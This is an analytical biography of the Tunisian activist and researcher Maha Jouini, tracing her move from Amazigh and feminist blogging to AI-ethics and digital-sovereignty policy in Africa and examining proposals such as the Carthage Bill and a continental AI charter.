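# Maha Jouini: career and work on AI ethics in Africa and the Arab region

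## From blogging and women's rights campaigns to studying AI

Maha Jouini (sometimes spelled Meha) is a Tunisian writer, human rights advocate and researcher on artificial intelligence policy. She is vice-president of AFRIA, the Agence Francophone et Africaine de l'Intelligence Artificielle, and a research fellow at the Global Center on AI Governance. Her career has spanned Tunisia, China, Mauritania and South Africa, according to allAfrica's *Maha Jouini, l'experte tunisienne qui a transformé son cancer en innovation* (2026), a portrait from the Tunis newspaper La Presse. She also spent two or three years in Ethiopia before going to China.

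Jouini works on AI governance, the laws, policies, institutions and standards that direct how people build and use AI. She argues that African countries should help shape the technology and not only adopt tools that others design. Much of her argument is about digital sovereignty, a country's or region's control over its own data, digital infrastructure and technology choices.

Jouini came to AI policy through blogging, indigenous rights and a continental campaign against child marriage, and some of her current arguments about AI are ones she was already making about feminism in 2015. The record of her career is patchy. Most of it consists of short biographies that she or her hosts supplied, and they differ on job titles, dates and even which Chinese university she attended.

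### Blogging after the revolution

Her first job was as team leader and digital communications assistant at Tunivisions, a Tunisian media group, according to *Maha Jouini*, a staff profile from the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center places her there around the revolution of 2011, when protests drove President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali from power, and credits her with helping to shape young people's engagement in the democratic transition. It gives no details, so the claim about her influence is hard to assess.

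Jouini described her blogging in a 2015 interview published by AfriSIG, the African School on Internet Governance. She began after 2011, wanting to tell people that "this is not an Arab Spring, it's a democratic spring." The name mattered to her because she is Amazigh, a member of the indigenous people of North Africa whom outsiders often call Berbers. In her view, calling the uprisings Arab left people like her out of their own revolution.

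She wrote for French, Algerian, Libyan and Moroccan platforms that dealt with Amazigh rights. Her subjects included powerful women in Amazigh history and the double standards around virginity, which could keep a woman from marrying. She estimated her following at around a million, mostly among marginalised communities such as Kurds and Tuaregs. No count supports this figure, and it may include the readers of every site that carried her articles. She also translated for Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, and sat on the executive board of a regional coalition of women human rights defenders.

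The work carried some risk. Fundamentalist groups had threatened Jouini on social media, according to *Maha Jouini*, a staff profile from FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups where she later helped with translation and communications. The profile also lists her as a member of the protection organisation Front Line Defenders since 2014.

Her feminism and her Amazigh advocacy were nearly one position. In *Maha Jouini*, a podcast with the Nala Feminist Collective recorded some years later, she argued that Pan-Arabism had failed as a movement, that pre-colonial culture was matriarchal and that indigenous culture was feminist culture. Her account of pre-colonial history is sweeping. Descent through the mother is well documented among the Tuareg, but that is far from showing that women generally held power across pre-colonial North Africa. Her account lets her present women's rights as something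 North Africans can recover from their own past rather than import.

### The campaign against child marriage

Jouini also worked on migrants' rights and the prevention of gender-based violence at the Arab Institute for Human Rights in Tunis. The Global Center on AI Governance gives no dates for this work. It would fit best between her time at Tunivisions and her move to Ethiopia, but that is a guess.

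In Ethiopia, Jouini worked for the African Union's campaign to end child marriage. The African Union dates the launch to 29 May 2014, at a conference of social development ministers in Addis Ababa. According to Girls Not Brides' *African Union launches its first-ever campaign to end child marriage*, the African Union planned to work with the UN agencies UNICEF and UNFPA for two years, pressing African governments to adopt strategies against the practice. At the time, about 15 million girls a year were marrying before the age of 18, and 15 of the 20 countries with the highest rates were in Africa. The campaign then held public launches country by country. Cameroon's, the sixteenth, used sport to draw attention. Such a campaign needs people who can write, translate and run social media accounts, as Jouini had done since the revolution.

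Sources describe her job differently. In Sessionize's *Maha Jouini*, a conference-speaker profile for which she supplied the text, she calls herself a "media assistant" from 2015 to 2017. She uses the same title in *AI Ethics initiative in North Africa*, a presentation from the African Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology, which she later founded. The Short Story Project's *Maha Jouini*, an author biography on a fiction site, calls her a "media coordinator" and places her in Ethiopia from late 2014 to 2017. The Global Center on AI Governance describes her as "Regional Advocacy & Digital communication officer" and says she shaped research and policy strategies that fed into continent-wide protection frameworks.

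The most modest title is probably the safest, since she gave it herself and people rarely understate their own jobs. It also suggests that the claim about continental frameworks may give her too much credit, though an assistant on a small team may well do more than her title implies. FRIDA says she worked for the campaign for two years, which fits 2015 to 2017 slightly better than a start in 2014.

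Both dates could be right if Jouini arrived in Addis Ababa as a volunteer late in 2014 and joined the campaign the next year, though none of the biographies gives this sequence explicitly. She told Glamour, in *AFRIA President Maha Jouini on AI ethics, digital sovereignty*, that she had spent time in the African Union's youth volunteer programme, translating documents into Arabic and writing for Arab audiences. By September 2015, she was living in Addis Ababa and working with the campaign.

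One version of Wikipedia's *Maha Jouini* adds another confusion by dating her work at AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, to the same years. The agency is in South Africa, and her time there came after China and Mauritania. She also advised the African Union's youth envoy on campaigns against child marriage and female genital mutilation. That must have been later too, because the envoy's post was created only in 2018.

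### The 2015 interview

AfriSIG is a short course for Africans who want a say in how the internet is run, including who sets its technical rules, what companies and states may do on it, and which rights its users have. Jouini attended the 2015 session in Addis Ababa and a related meeting on gender and internet governance. Leila Nachawati of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that works on internet rights, interviewed her there.

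When Nachawati asked how the internet had affected her activism, Jouini said blogging had been "the only way for me to publicly express who I am". She said commercial media would not carry the views of minorities, especially in a region whose governments wanted a unified society without diversity. The internet had let her get around both the media and the governments, and had put her in touch with people she could never have met offline.

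The course taught her how business, governments and civil society viewed the internet, and she now saw net neutrality (the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike) and women's rights "from a richer point of view". It also introduced her to legal instruments, including African charters and CEDAW, the United Nations convention on discrimination against women. She wanted to read these from the position of an internet user, since threats to women were moving online. The idea is modest and practical, because it needs no new treaty. She also hoped to put into practice the Feminist Principles of the Internet, a set of commitments that APC had promoted. She noted that colleagues from south of the Sahara were surprised to find a Tunisian so enthusiastic about pan-African causes.

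Asked what future she wanted for women, Jouini described feminism as her way of expressing herself as she chose, in a long skirt or a short one, with her hair covered or not. She said that walking down the main avenue of Tunis without anyone touching or harassing her would be "a dream come true". She told Nachawati that at international gender meetings she insisted that she was a feminist from her own background. "We don't need the Western frameworks of feminism," she said, objecting that outsiders often imposed them on other regions. She said women in her region should "build our own fight, our own frameworks".

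This is in slight tension with her praise for CEDAW, a UN convention. But the two are consistent if she objects to imposition rather than to foreign origin as such. She was happy to use the convention for her own ends, but would not accept other people deciding for her what the fight was about.

### The same argument, applied to AI

AI does not come up in the 2015 interview, and there is no sign that Jouini was then preparing for a career in it. Still, what she said closely resembles her later remarks, especially those in Expertise France's *AI has the most benefit in the complex environment of developing economies*, a 2024 joint interview with the Senegalese AI researcher Seydina Ndiaye. Asked how non-specialists could come to understand AI, Jouini replied that Arabs and Africans could not build on Western narratives and had to "create their own language, and their own definitions" of AI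 and its governance. She argued that digital change had until then come through outside experts, although problems differ from place to place and each country needs its own solutions.

The reasoning is the same as in 2015. People in one part of the world develop a framework for their own circumstances, and others receive it as if it were universal. It fits the recipients badly, so they need to build their own.

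The argument is harder to act on when it concerns AI. A Tunisian feminist can easily reject a foreign theory, but a government that rejects foreign AI has to find the data, computing power and trained people to replace it. Ndiaye pointed out in the same interview that developing economies are short of computing power, energy and investment. Jouini's argument about AI was therefore also economic, unlike her remarks on feminism. She warned that without digital sovereignty there would be "a digital colonisation", with large data companies tightening their hold on African economies. In *Building an AI-powered Africa, by Africans for Africans* (Nkhwashu, 2025), she added that only 1% of the data in most AI models comes from the global south, so Africans cannot expect those models to meet their needs. She gave no source for the figure, which is best read as a rough indication of a real imbalance.

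In 2015 Jouini used the internet to get around gatekeepers, but in later interviews she describes technology companies as the gatekeepers, with products that carry the foreign framework.

Jouini's later argument has the same difficulty as her earlier one, which is deciding who gets to speak for the region once it has its own framework. Her complaint in 2015 was partly against North African and Middle Eastern governments, which she thought did not believe in diversity. Such a government could write an AI strategy that leaves out Amazigh speakers as thoroughly as anything from California. She seems aware of this. She told Nkhwashu that making technology policy democratic "starts in non-urban areas" and requires several languages, and she had set up AI training in Arabic for underserved communities. This approach is better than national control alone, but it leaves open what should happen when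 a government disagrees.

### Fiction

Jouini was also writing stories. On the Nala Feminist Collective podcast, she traced the habit to her mother, who excused her from housework and told anyone who asked that her daughter was reading. The Short Story Project describes her prose as inseparable from her human rights work and calls it "a true act of resistance" in which she records victories over patriarchal authority.

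Jouini's best-known book is called "Lover from Ifrikeya" in her own biographies and "A Lover from Africa" in *Podcast with Maha Jouini* (2022), from the American University of Beirut's Asfari Institute. These are almost certainly the same book, because *Ifriqiya* is the medieval Arabic name for the lands around Tunisia and, with a slightly different spelling, the modern Arabic word for Africa. The double meaning fits Jouini's insistence that Tunisia is African, but an English translator has to choose one sense.

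In 2018 Maghreb Voices, a US-funded Arabic news platform, named her its personality of the year. On Sessionize she attributes the award to the book's success, while The Short Story Project attributes it to her influence on social media. The first explanation requires the book to have been out by 2018, but the Asfari Institute called it recent in January 2022. The institute may have meant a later edition or used the word loosely. Both explanations come from biographies rather than from Maghreb Voices, so the reason for the award is less certain than the award itself.

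### Degrees, courses and the university in Tianjin

Her education is the least certain part of her biography. Wikipedia has the fullest list, but it includes several items that none of the other biographies support.

| Study | Where | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's in French language and civilisation | Unstated | Wikipedia |
| "Highest Diploma" in computer science | Unstated | Wikipedia |
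| Master's in applied technology | Unstated | Wikipedia |
| Master's in history, then in progress | Unstated | FRIDA |
| Master's in AI and new technology | Tianjin, China | Jouini, on Sessionize and in her African Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology presentation; Wikipedia |
| AI policy programme | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Wikipedia; on Sessionize Jouini calls herself a "fellow researcher" there |
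| Courses on African AI policy | University of Cape Town | Wikipedia |
| Studies in African institutional governance, especially the African Union Commission | University of the Witwatersrand, Johannesburg | Wikipedia |

The Center for AI and Digital Policy is an American non-profit that trains people to analyse national AI policies. Its programme, like the Cape Town courses, is further training and not a degree. Wikipedia lists a subject for her studies at the Witwatersrand but no qualification. Nobody reports that she finished the master's in history. The master's in applied technology could be the Tianjin degree under another name, although Wikipedia lists the two separately. The date of her computing diploma is unclear, but if she took it before going to China, she was less new to the technology than her years of campaigning suggest.

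Sources name different universities in Tianjin. Jouini writes "University of Education and Technology", the Asfari Institute gives Tianjin University of Technology and Education, and The Short Story Project describes her as a researcher in AI and art at Tianjin University of Science and Technology. The last two are real and separate institutions. Her degree most likely came from Tianjin University of Technology and Education, because her own version looks like that name with two words swapped, an easy mistake when translating from Chinese.

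Jouini could plausibly have studied at that university, based on China Daily's (2022) report. It has sent more than 500 teachers to Asian and African countries and helped build a vocational training workshop in Ethiopia, which opened in April 2021. The university then turned towards AI. This doesn't prove that Jouini studied there, and the turn to AI may have come too late to affect her course. Only one biography gives the Science and Technology version, and it refers to research, not a degree. That version may be a mistake, or she may have had a second affiliation.

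No biography gives a date for the degree. She left Ethiopia in 2017. According to the Asfari Institute, she had moved from China to Mauritania by January 2022 to start a digital transformation business, so she probably studied for the degree between 2017 and 2022. She also based the African Center in Mauritania.

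## The African Center and the proposed Carthage Bill on AI ethics

According to the career story the Asfari Institute published in January 2022, Jouini went to Mauritania because she thought the country needed help going digital and because she wanted to give something back to her region. She had trouble finding investors for her start-up and complained that governments and rich people preferred to invest in property rather than in companies that might grow. The story does not mention the African Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology.

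None of her biographies gives a founding date for the Center. The best clue is in its slides on the Carthage Bill, which are on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. In them, the Center dates the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to "last year". The Blueprint came out in October 2022, so the slides are from 2023. The Center also writes that it joined a Google programme for women in technology "last year", which, taken literally, means it existed in 2022, perhaps only months after the Asfari story. It may have grown out of the start-up, but that is a guess.

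Expertise France still introduced Jouini as the African Center's founder in spring 2024, but her later biography at the Global Center on AI Governance leaves out the African Center. There is no public sign of recent activity, and the African Center's website appears to be offline. It has probably stopped work, although nobody seems to have announced a closure.

### Lectures, training and a hackathon

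The Center said it promoted AI policy in Africa, did research and taught programming and digital skills to women and young people. It also listed several memberships, including a roundtable on feminist AI run by the German development agency GIZ and the group FemAI. These memberships show that Jouini had contacts abroad, but they are little evidence of what the Center did.

Its lectures are better documented. Jouini recorded "AI Ethics and Hate Speech", on the Middle East and North Africa, for the online course AI Ethics: Global Perspectives. Hate speech was a natural subject for her, since fundamentalists had threatened her on social media. The Living Library's *AI Ethics* announced the lecture alongside modules on dentistry and peacebuilding. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, describes the course as 19 modules for data scientists, policymakers and business leaders, each with a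 video and further reading.

The Center also said it had published a report on the "potential opportunities" of using AI for environmental sustainability in North Africa. Its title suggests that the report surveyed possible uses and did not test any. Jouini recorded a lecture on the same topic for the course.

The training is less clear, because the African Center gave no numbers. The Global Center on AI Governance credits Jouini with mobile phone-based digital literacy programmes for women and girls without schooling in rural Mauritania, but says she ran them as a consultant to a private-sector group. These programmes could be the African Center's training under another description, or a separate job.

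In 2023 Jouini was African coordinator of the Global Responsible AI Hackathon, a contest to build prototypes that would help organisations use AI more responsibly. Women in AI's *Global responsible AI hackathon 2023* shows that Women in AI organised the contest, though Jouini attributes it on Sessionize to the "Woman in AI Ethics Initiative". Women in AI Ethics is a different organisation, known for its lists of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics". Its *WAIE Impact Report* (2024) dates the first list to 2018. The two organisations are easy to confuse, and the Center belonged to the Women in AI Ethics network.

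Teams developed their ideas over several months and finished them online on 3–5 November. Regional leaders were also to hold in-person events, which was presumably Jouini's role in Africa. The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova contributed 166,858 kronor, and its record lists three topics: power and influence, unpaid housework and care, and gender-based violence (Vinnova, 2024). GardAI won $7,500 for a project on violence, while EquaTask and TIUSE won $5,000 and $2,500 for projects on unpaid care.

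Jouini told Glamour that the event showed how cooperation between sectors can produce AI "aligned with local needs and values". The Vinnova record does not include where the winning teams came from or whether anyone later used their prototypes, so it is not enough to confirm her conclusion.

### The 2022 recognition

Jouini writes on Sessionize that in 2022 UNESCO and the Asfari Institute considered her "among top 20 woman change makers pioneers in MENA" (the Middle East and North Africa). She attributes this to her work on women's digital rights and her distinction in AI. A 2026 profile describes the honour as limited to Arab women in AI.

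The original list, Active Arab Voices' *Regional Storytelling*, is still online. It fits the earlier wording better, but the word "top" doesn't fit because the list's 20 career stories are not ranked. They include those of a Lebanese mountaineer, a Jordanian journalist and an Egyptian lawyer who sued after the authorities stopped women graduates from applying for judicial posts. Jouini appears as "Entrepreneur and Author".

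The project ran in 2021–2022 in partnership with UNESCO and the Issam Fares Institute, a policy institute. The Asfari Institute's *Role Models for Girls and Young Women in the Arab Region* explains that the project aimed to counter gender stereotypes about careers by offering girls role models. Being selected was a distinction, and Jouini's story covers her AI degree, but the list was not specifically about AI, and the phrase "top 20" seems to come from the number of stories.

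### The case for a Carthage Bill

The Center's most ambitious plan was a "Carthage Bill for AI Ethics". Its slides give reasons for such a bill and a date for publishing it, but no proposed articles.

The Center begins with China and the United States. It distinguishes the work of three Chinese bodies. The Cyberspace Administration writes rules for online algorithms, with a focus on public opinion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology develops tools for testing and certifying "trustworthy AI". The Ministry of Science and Technology sets ethical principles and promotes ethics review boards inside companies and research institutions.

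For the United States, the Center describes the Blueprint, a White House document without legal force. It announces five principles but lists only four:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have protection from abusive uses of their data.
- People should be able to get help from a human instead of a computer where appropriate.

The missing principle is notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.

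The Center makes the point of its comparison by quoting the American futurist Amy Webb, who wrote in 2019 that two countries, America and China, were building the future of AI. If she was right, other countries will live with technology and rules that suit those two. The Blueprint's subtitle refers to systems that work "for the American people". The Center does not assess which country's approach works better, and it leaves out the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act.

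The "bill" in the name may mean a declaration, as in a bill of rights. In the Blueprint, the Center planned to publish and debate the text but did not mention putting it before a parliament.

The argument for a specifically African ethics rests on whom AI harms. The Center warned that AI deepens prejudice against already marginalised people, makes surveillance and propaganda easier, and threatens jobs that support "entire families and communities". The last point is perhaps the most distinctive, because a lost job does more damage where one wage supports many relatives. The only positive value the Center names is "equity and inclusion", which the American document also endorses in its way.

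The Center introduces Carthage, the ancient city near modern Tunis, under the heading "we are ethical since 3000 years!" In Book II of the *Politics*, Aristotle discusses Carthage's constitution as one of the better ones, along with those of Sparta and Crete. The Center attributes this praise to Carthage's balance of power, which combined monarchical, aristocratic and democratic elements.

That is fair, but Aristotle also complained that the Carthaginians sold their highest offices, which made wealth count for more than merit, and that they let one man hold several posts. The Center could have used these criticisms, since it worried about AI concentrating power.

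Carthage is also an odd emblem for an Amazigh writer. Phoenician settlers from what is now Lebanon founded the city, and its rulers taxed the indigenous Libyans so heavily that they joined a major revolt around 240 BC. The Center wrote that Carthage stood for national sovereignty and, since the revolution in Tunisia, for democracy and citizen participation. Those associations probably work for Tunisians, but it is less clear what the name would mean to people in Senegal or Ghana.

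### A publication date but no text

The Center planned to publish the Bill on 14 January 2024, the thirteenth anniversary of Ben Ali's departure, "in the memory of the Arabic Spring". In 2015 Jouini had objected to calling the uprisings Arab. The date was also a pointed choice because President Kais Saied, who suspended parliament in July 2021, had moved the official anniversary of the revolution to 17 December. The slides refer to a "coup d'Etat", the term Saied's opponents use for the events of 2021. The Center wanted publication to be followed by national and regional debates based on the Bill, and a campaign for internet freedom and wider access to AI.

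No text of the Bill appears to have been published on that date or since, and searches for one lead only to the slides. Jouini did not mention the Bill to Expertise France that spring, even when asked which ethical principles should guide AI. The available evidence suggests that the Carthage Bill was only a proposal to write a bill, though a version in Arabic or French may have circulated privately or on the Center's website.

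### Did Africa have no AI ethics?

The Center's main factual claim, that Africa and South America had produced "no report, principle or ethical code" to guide AI, was wrong by 2023. Mauritius had adopted a national AI strategy in 2018, which *The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa* (Jain, 2026) describes as the first in Africa. Algeria presented a strategy in January 2021, and Egypt had published a full one online.

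It would have been more accurate to make the narrower claim that North African governments had plans for using AI to help their economies but had written little about its risks to people's rights. Egypt promised in its strategy to monitor ethical principles but did not specify them, and the public summaries of Algeria's strategy barely mentioned ethics. A short statement of principles could have helped to fill that gap.

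In 2024, the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy, and Mauritania's digital ministry, MTNIMA, drafted *The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Mauritania* (2024), a plan for 2025–2029. Its priorities include data protection and cooperation on AI regulation. There is no sign that the Center contributed to Mauritania's plan.

### Tunisia's delayed strategy

The slides also list "advocacy" for an AI policy roadmap in Tunisia, with a note that it had "stopped since the coup d'Etat". It isn't clear whether the Center meant that the roadmap had stopped or only the advocacy for it.

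Tunisia had set up a task force in 2018 to prepare a national strategy. *Tunisia AI Roadmap* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists a non-binding roadmap for 2021–2025 as complete. The roadmap's aims included AI skills, computing infrastructure, open data and pilot projects. These dates imply that work continued after July 2021, but the entry is weak evidence against the Center's account because Tunisia's contact point added it only in July 2025 and it reports no results.

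A full strategy took longer, and in November 2024 Sofiene Hemissi, the minister of communication technologies, said one would launch in 2025, according to Noqta's *Tunisia Unveils New Digital Transformation and AI Strategy*. Jouini told Glamour that Tunisia was launching its strategy "this month", with a focus on economic development. She also praised Tunisia's "promising coordination" of talent, infrastructure, research and ethics, a much more positive judgement than the one in the slides.

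In August 2026, Hemissi presented the outlines of a strategy for 2026–2030 to a ministerial council, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie: IA* (2026). The government promised to respect privacy and constitutional rights. Bahoury's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) is critical of the strategy, and its headline refers to the strategy's "flou", or vagueness.

A month earlier, Tunisia had ranked 110th of 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which Jouini has done research. Khdimallah (2026), in *IA responsable*, gives its score as 16.37 points, against 35.62 for Morocco and 29.24 for Libya. But the headline of the allAfrica report puts Tunisia in the world's top 30 for scientific publications, so the country seems to lack governance more than expertise.

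That August the Tunisian association Atuge published a white paper proposing a national AI strategy and invited government, companies and associations to discuss and improve it, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie: Intelligence Artificielle* (2026). The Center had planned something similar, but the Carthage Bill gave people no text to discuss.

### The Expertise France interview

Jouini explained her view of AI more fully in the 2024 interview with Seydina Ndiaye. When Expertise France, the French technical cooperation agency, asked her to define AI, she said machines "are given a form of consciousness" and start making decisions in place of people. Ndiaye described AI as a capacity that lets computers behave in ways that resemble human behaviour.

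Ndiaye's definition is safer because it covers only what an observer can see. Nobody has shown that AI systems are conscious, and a definition should not settle that question. The reference to consciousness may come partly from translation, since the French *conscience* can also mean awareness. Jouini's argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, because her concern is that people hand decisions to machines, which can do harm whether or not the machines are aware of anything.

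She also called AI "the mirror of an unfair reality, made up of stereotypes and prejudices". She said it defined her first as a woman, a Muslim and an Arab, identities that had sometimes hindered her career. She cited a UNESCO figure that women make up less than 20% of AI experts. Her statement that African women "don't have access to higher education" was too broad, as women are a majority of university students in Tunisia.

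Her remedy was good governance, with national strategies and more laws on cybercrime and data security. She wanted philosophers, sociologists, lawyers and clerics involved as well as engineers. She did not discuss the risk that governments may use cybercrime laws against their critics. Tunisia adopted such a law, Decree-Law 54, in 2022, and the authorities have used its ban on false news to prosecute journalists and critics.

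Jouini's largest claim was that digital sovereignty would let poor countries escape poverty, create opportunities and reduce their debt. The agency's annual report carried a shorter version headlined *Digital sovereignty will allow countries to come out of poverty*. She did not explain how. Presumably, countries that own their systems and data would keep money that now goes abroad. But a government that borrows to build its own systems could end up with more debt.

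Ndiaye suggested taking AI that already works elsewhere and adapting it to local problems, which would be cheaper. One example was KERA, a Senegalese start-up that collects information from patients before they see a doctor, which shortens the consultation. Another was a project that maps rice crops in Senegal and estimates their yields.

In UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (January 2024), Ndiaye had warned of a new colonisation if foreign companies kept feeding on African data without involving local people. He and Jouini agreed about the danger but differed on how much a country must build for itself. Jouini wanted each country to "implement its own coding and regulation systems". For a country as poor as Mauritania, adapting existing tools looks more affordable, but it leaves the country exposed if a foreign supplier raises its prices or withdraws the service.

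## Policy research and proposals from Senegal and South Africa

Around the time of the Carthage Bill, Jouini also did research in Senegal for the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), a country-by-country assessment of commitments and action on responsible AI. Through this work, she saw up close what one African government had written and done about AI. She later moved to South Africa and argued for a continent-wide charter.

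### How the index works and what it found in Senegal

The first edition of the index relied on 138 researchers, one for each country or territory. Each researcher completed a survey of 1,862 questions, 98 on each of 19 topics ranging from gender equality to public procurement (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, 2024). They looked for evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, and a separate team reviewed their answers.

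The survey covered three kinds of evidence: government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society. The project scored each kind from 0 to 100, then adjusted the scores using World Bank and Freedom House data on factors such as corruption, the rule of law and freedom of expression. A policy therefore counts for less in a country with an ineffective government. The published totals are consistent with weights of 40% for frameworks, 40% for government actions and 20% for work outside government.

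Under these weights, South Africa ranked first in Africa although it scored only 3.26 for government frameworks, as Pan African Visions (2024) reported. Its universities, companies and civil society groups scored 68.53. Adams and colleagues also warn that they did not measure whether AI systems meet responsible standards. A high score therefore shows that people in a country are working on responsible AI, but it does not show that the public is safe.

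Senegal came 56th in the full GIRAI (2026) ranking with 20.11 points, behind only South Africa, Morocco and Benin in Africa. It scored 26.76 for frameworks but 13.34 for government actions, so the government had apparently written more than it had carried out. Of the index's three broad topic areas, Senegal scored lowest on human rights, at 16.74.

On the positive side, Adams and colleagues noted that Senegal planned to improve how its government buys AI systems. The Global Center on AI Governance's *The outsized role of African civil society and universities* singles out the Polaris Association, which consulted young Senegalese about AI ethics in support of the national strategy.

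It is hard to tell how much of this was Jouini's work. The Global Center on AI Governance says she assessed ethical risks in Senegal's AI policies and talked to the people those policies affected. Adams and colleagues thank her among well over a hundred contributors, without giving anyone's role, and name a Senegalese organisation, the Global Research and Advocacy Group, as a partner. No separate report on Senegal under her name appears to be public.

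Later evidence suggests the gap between plans and practice persisted. Senegal's 2023 AI strategy called for impact assessments of high-risk systems, but the OECD lists no evaluation of it. IPAR (2026), a Senegalese policy institute, concluded that Senegal, Benin, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire still paid too little attention to responsible use. According to dig.watch's *Senegal*, the government has made digital sovereignty central to its "New Deal Technologique", a programme for 2025–2034 that it launched in February 2025.

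Senegal was not among the six African countries that scored above the world average in the second edition of the index, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The Center had changed its method, so this doesn't show that Senegal went backwards. Nigeria's score rose from 7.21 to 45.93 between the editions, and new policies alone probably can't explain the increase.

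### Johannesburg and AFRIA

By 2025 Jouini was a programme officer at AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, and a visiting researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Her contributor's note in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a collection edited by Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, lists both posts but does not describe her duties in either.

AUDA-NEPAD was a good place to follow African AI policy. It had published a report on AI and development with an African Union expert panel in 2021, and three of its staff contributed to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The strategy's acknowledgements list Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, but not Jouini.

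Jouini's other position was at AFRIA, where she was almost certainly vice-president. Her contributor's note and her 2025 interview with Nkhwashu both give that title, as does an article in Glamour, although its headline calls her president.

AFRIA's name suggests that it promotes AI in Africa and the French-speaking world. Jouini told Glamour that she wanted to end the exclusion of Francophone Africa from global discussions of AI. Her profiles do not describe AFRIA's programmes or members, and they do not connect it to any government, although the word "agency" may suggest a government body.

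### The case for "context-aware" design

Jouini's most substantial academic work is a chapter in *Trustworthy AI* that she wrote with Michael Zimba, of the Malawi University of Science and Technology, and Angella Ndaka, of the University of Otago in New Zealand. They ask how Africa can lead the design of its own AI and stop waiting for other continents to supply it.

Zimba, Jouini and Ndaka use "context-aware" more broadly than is usual in computing, where the term usually describes a system that responds to its surroundings, as a phone does when it changes the time zone. They never define it, but come closest when they call for AI "reflective of Africa's socio-cultural societies". This seems to require data from the places where people will use a system, and a design team that includes sociologists, ethicists and civil society leaders as well as engineers.

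They begin by noting that electricity and internet access are unreliable in many parts of Africa and that institutions collect data in incompatible formats. South Africa was the only country on the continent where large cloud companies hosted public services, so firms elsewhere had to buy and staff their own computing facilities. Skilled workers are scarce, and some who train in Africa leave to work abroad.

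The paper then argues that power lies with companies and funders, who decide early on what a system is for and whose knowledge counts. The eventual users are usually brought in only when it is ready for testing. By then, the designers' assumptions are already part of the product, and withdrawing it may not undo the damage. The paper cites research by Upol Ehsan and colleagues on how the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020 continued to affect students in Bangladesh after officials had abandoned it.

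Zimba, Jouini and Ndaka expect digital colonialism if African countries do nothing, with foreign firms extracting data and imposing their systems much as colonial powers extracted resources. They predict more dependence on foreign generative AI, a larger brain drain and fewer African projects. Jouini repeated several of these points in Glamour, including a definition of digital sovereignty from the French writer Pierre Bellanger, so this part of the chapter reflects her own views.

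Their practical advice is milder than the language about colonialism. They praise the low cost and large user communities of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two free toolkits for building AI, and recommend combining public and private tools. Google created TensorFlow and Facebook created PyTorch, so an African developer who follows this advice will still depend on American software, but will gain control by being able to inspect and change it.

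The paper surveys AI policies in five countries, and Egypt's charter for responsible AI is perhaps the best example of what it recommends. Under the charter, developers should work with a representative sample of the people a system is meant to help and are encouraged to consider its cultural effects. Foreign companies that bring AI products to Egypt must follow the charter too.

Such rules can be difficult to adopt. In Kenya, a proposed law would have created a professional society to regulate people working in robotics and AI. Kenyan technology companies objected that it would discourage innovation and investment, and parliament had not passed it when the chapter was written. The authors want African firms like these to lead the design of AI, but they do not explore this conflict.

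The chapter also divides the countries it surveys into Anglophone and Francophone, and counts Egypt as Anglophone. Sorting countries by European language is a strange choice in a chapter about cultural context. It leaves no place for Arabic, although the chapter notes that Egypt's strategy treats Arabic language processing as vital.

Their recommendations are mostly for governments and universities:

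- Each country should set its own AI agenda and invest in the infrastructure to carry it out.
- Universities should recruit and keep specialists, and governments should teach the public about AI, with particular attention to groups that technology developers tend to overlook.
- New rules should combine African values with international principles, including those of UNESCO and the Windhoek Statement, which southern African countries agreed in 2022.
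- Businesses in Africa and the diaspora should put money into AI research instead of land and construction.

The last recommendation sounds like Jouini, who had complained in Mauritania that investors preferred property to start-ups. But all three authors share responsibility for the chapter, which does not identify who wrote each part.

The argument about design is plausible, and the authors give good reasons to involve users earlier. But they describe no system built the way they recommend, and they don't compare one with an adapted foreign system. The case for local design therefore rests mainly on the harm that badly fitting systems do, and adaptation might prevent much of that harm for less money.

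### From data to a continental charter

Jouini turned this argument into a political proposal in an article for iAfrica, written for Africa Month in 2025. She begins by describing Africa as "rich in data but poor in agency" because Africans produce enormous amounts of data through mobile phones, financial apps, climate sensors and genetic research, but foreign companies process and profit from it.

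She then argues that anyone who imports software also imports "systems of logic, values, and control". Her examples are facial recognition that misidentifies Black faces and automated lending that quietly excludes women and young people. More representative training data should help with facial recognition. But if local banks have always refused women loans, a lender's software might learn to exclude women even when trained on accurate local records, so African data would not be enough to make it fair.

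Jouini proposes basing AI policy on Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which people are understood through their relations with others. She derives three requirements from it. People should judge what is fair or private in light of African cultures; civil society, universities and traditional leaders should help write policy; and AI should work in African languages, including Arabic, Swahili, Wolof and Amazigh.

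Jouini proposes a Continental Charter on AI and Data Sovereignty with five pillars: data ownership and protection, ethical guidelines, public infrastructure, regional councils and education. She says it should build on the African Union's Digital Transformation Strategy for 2020–2030, which she considers a solid start that governments have been slow to implement.

Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Jouini writes that more than 80% of "this infrastructure" depends on foreign platforms and credits "Research ICT Africa, 2023", a South African policy institute, but without a title the study can't be identified. It is also unclear what the percentage measures, since phone networks, payment apps and genetic databases are very different things. She gives no source for her figure of 1% for the global south's share of AI training data, which could refer to the languages in the data, the places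 it describes or the location of the people who produced it. Each would give a different number.

Both claims are reasonable in direction, and the African Union also says that the data behind AI systems usually comes from developed countries. But neither percentage is reliable enough to use as a target or baseline in a charter.

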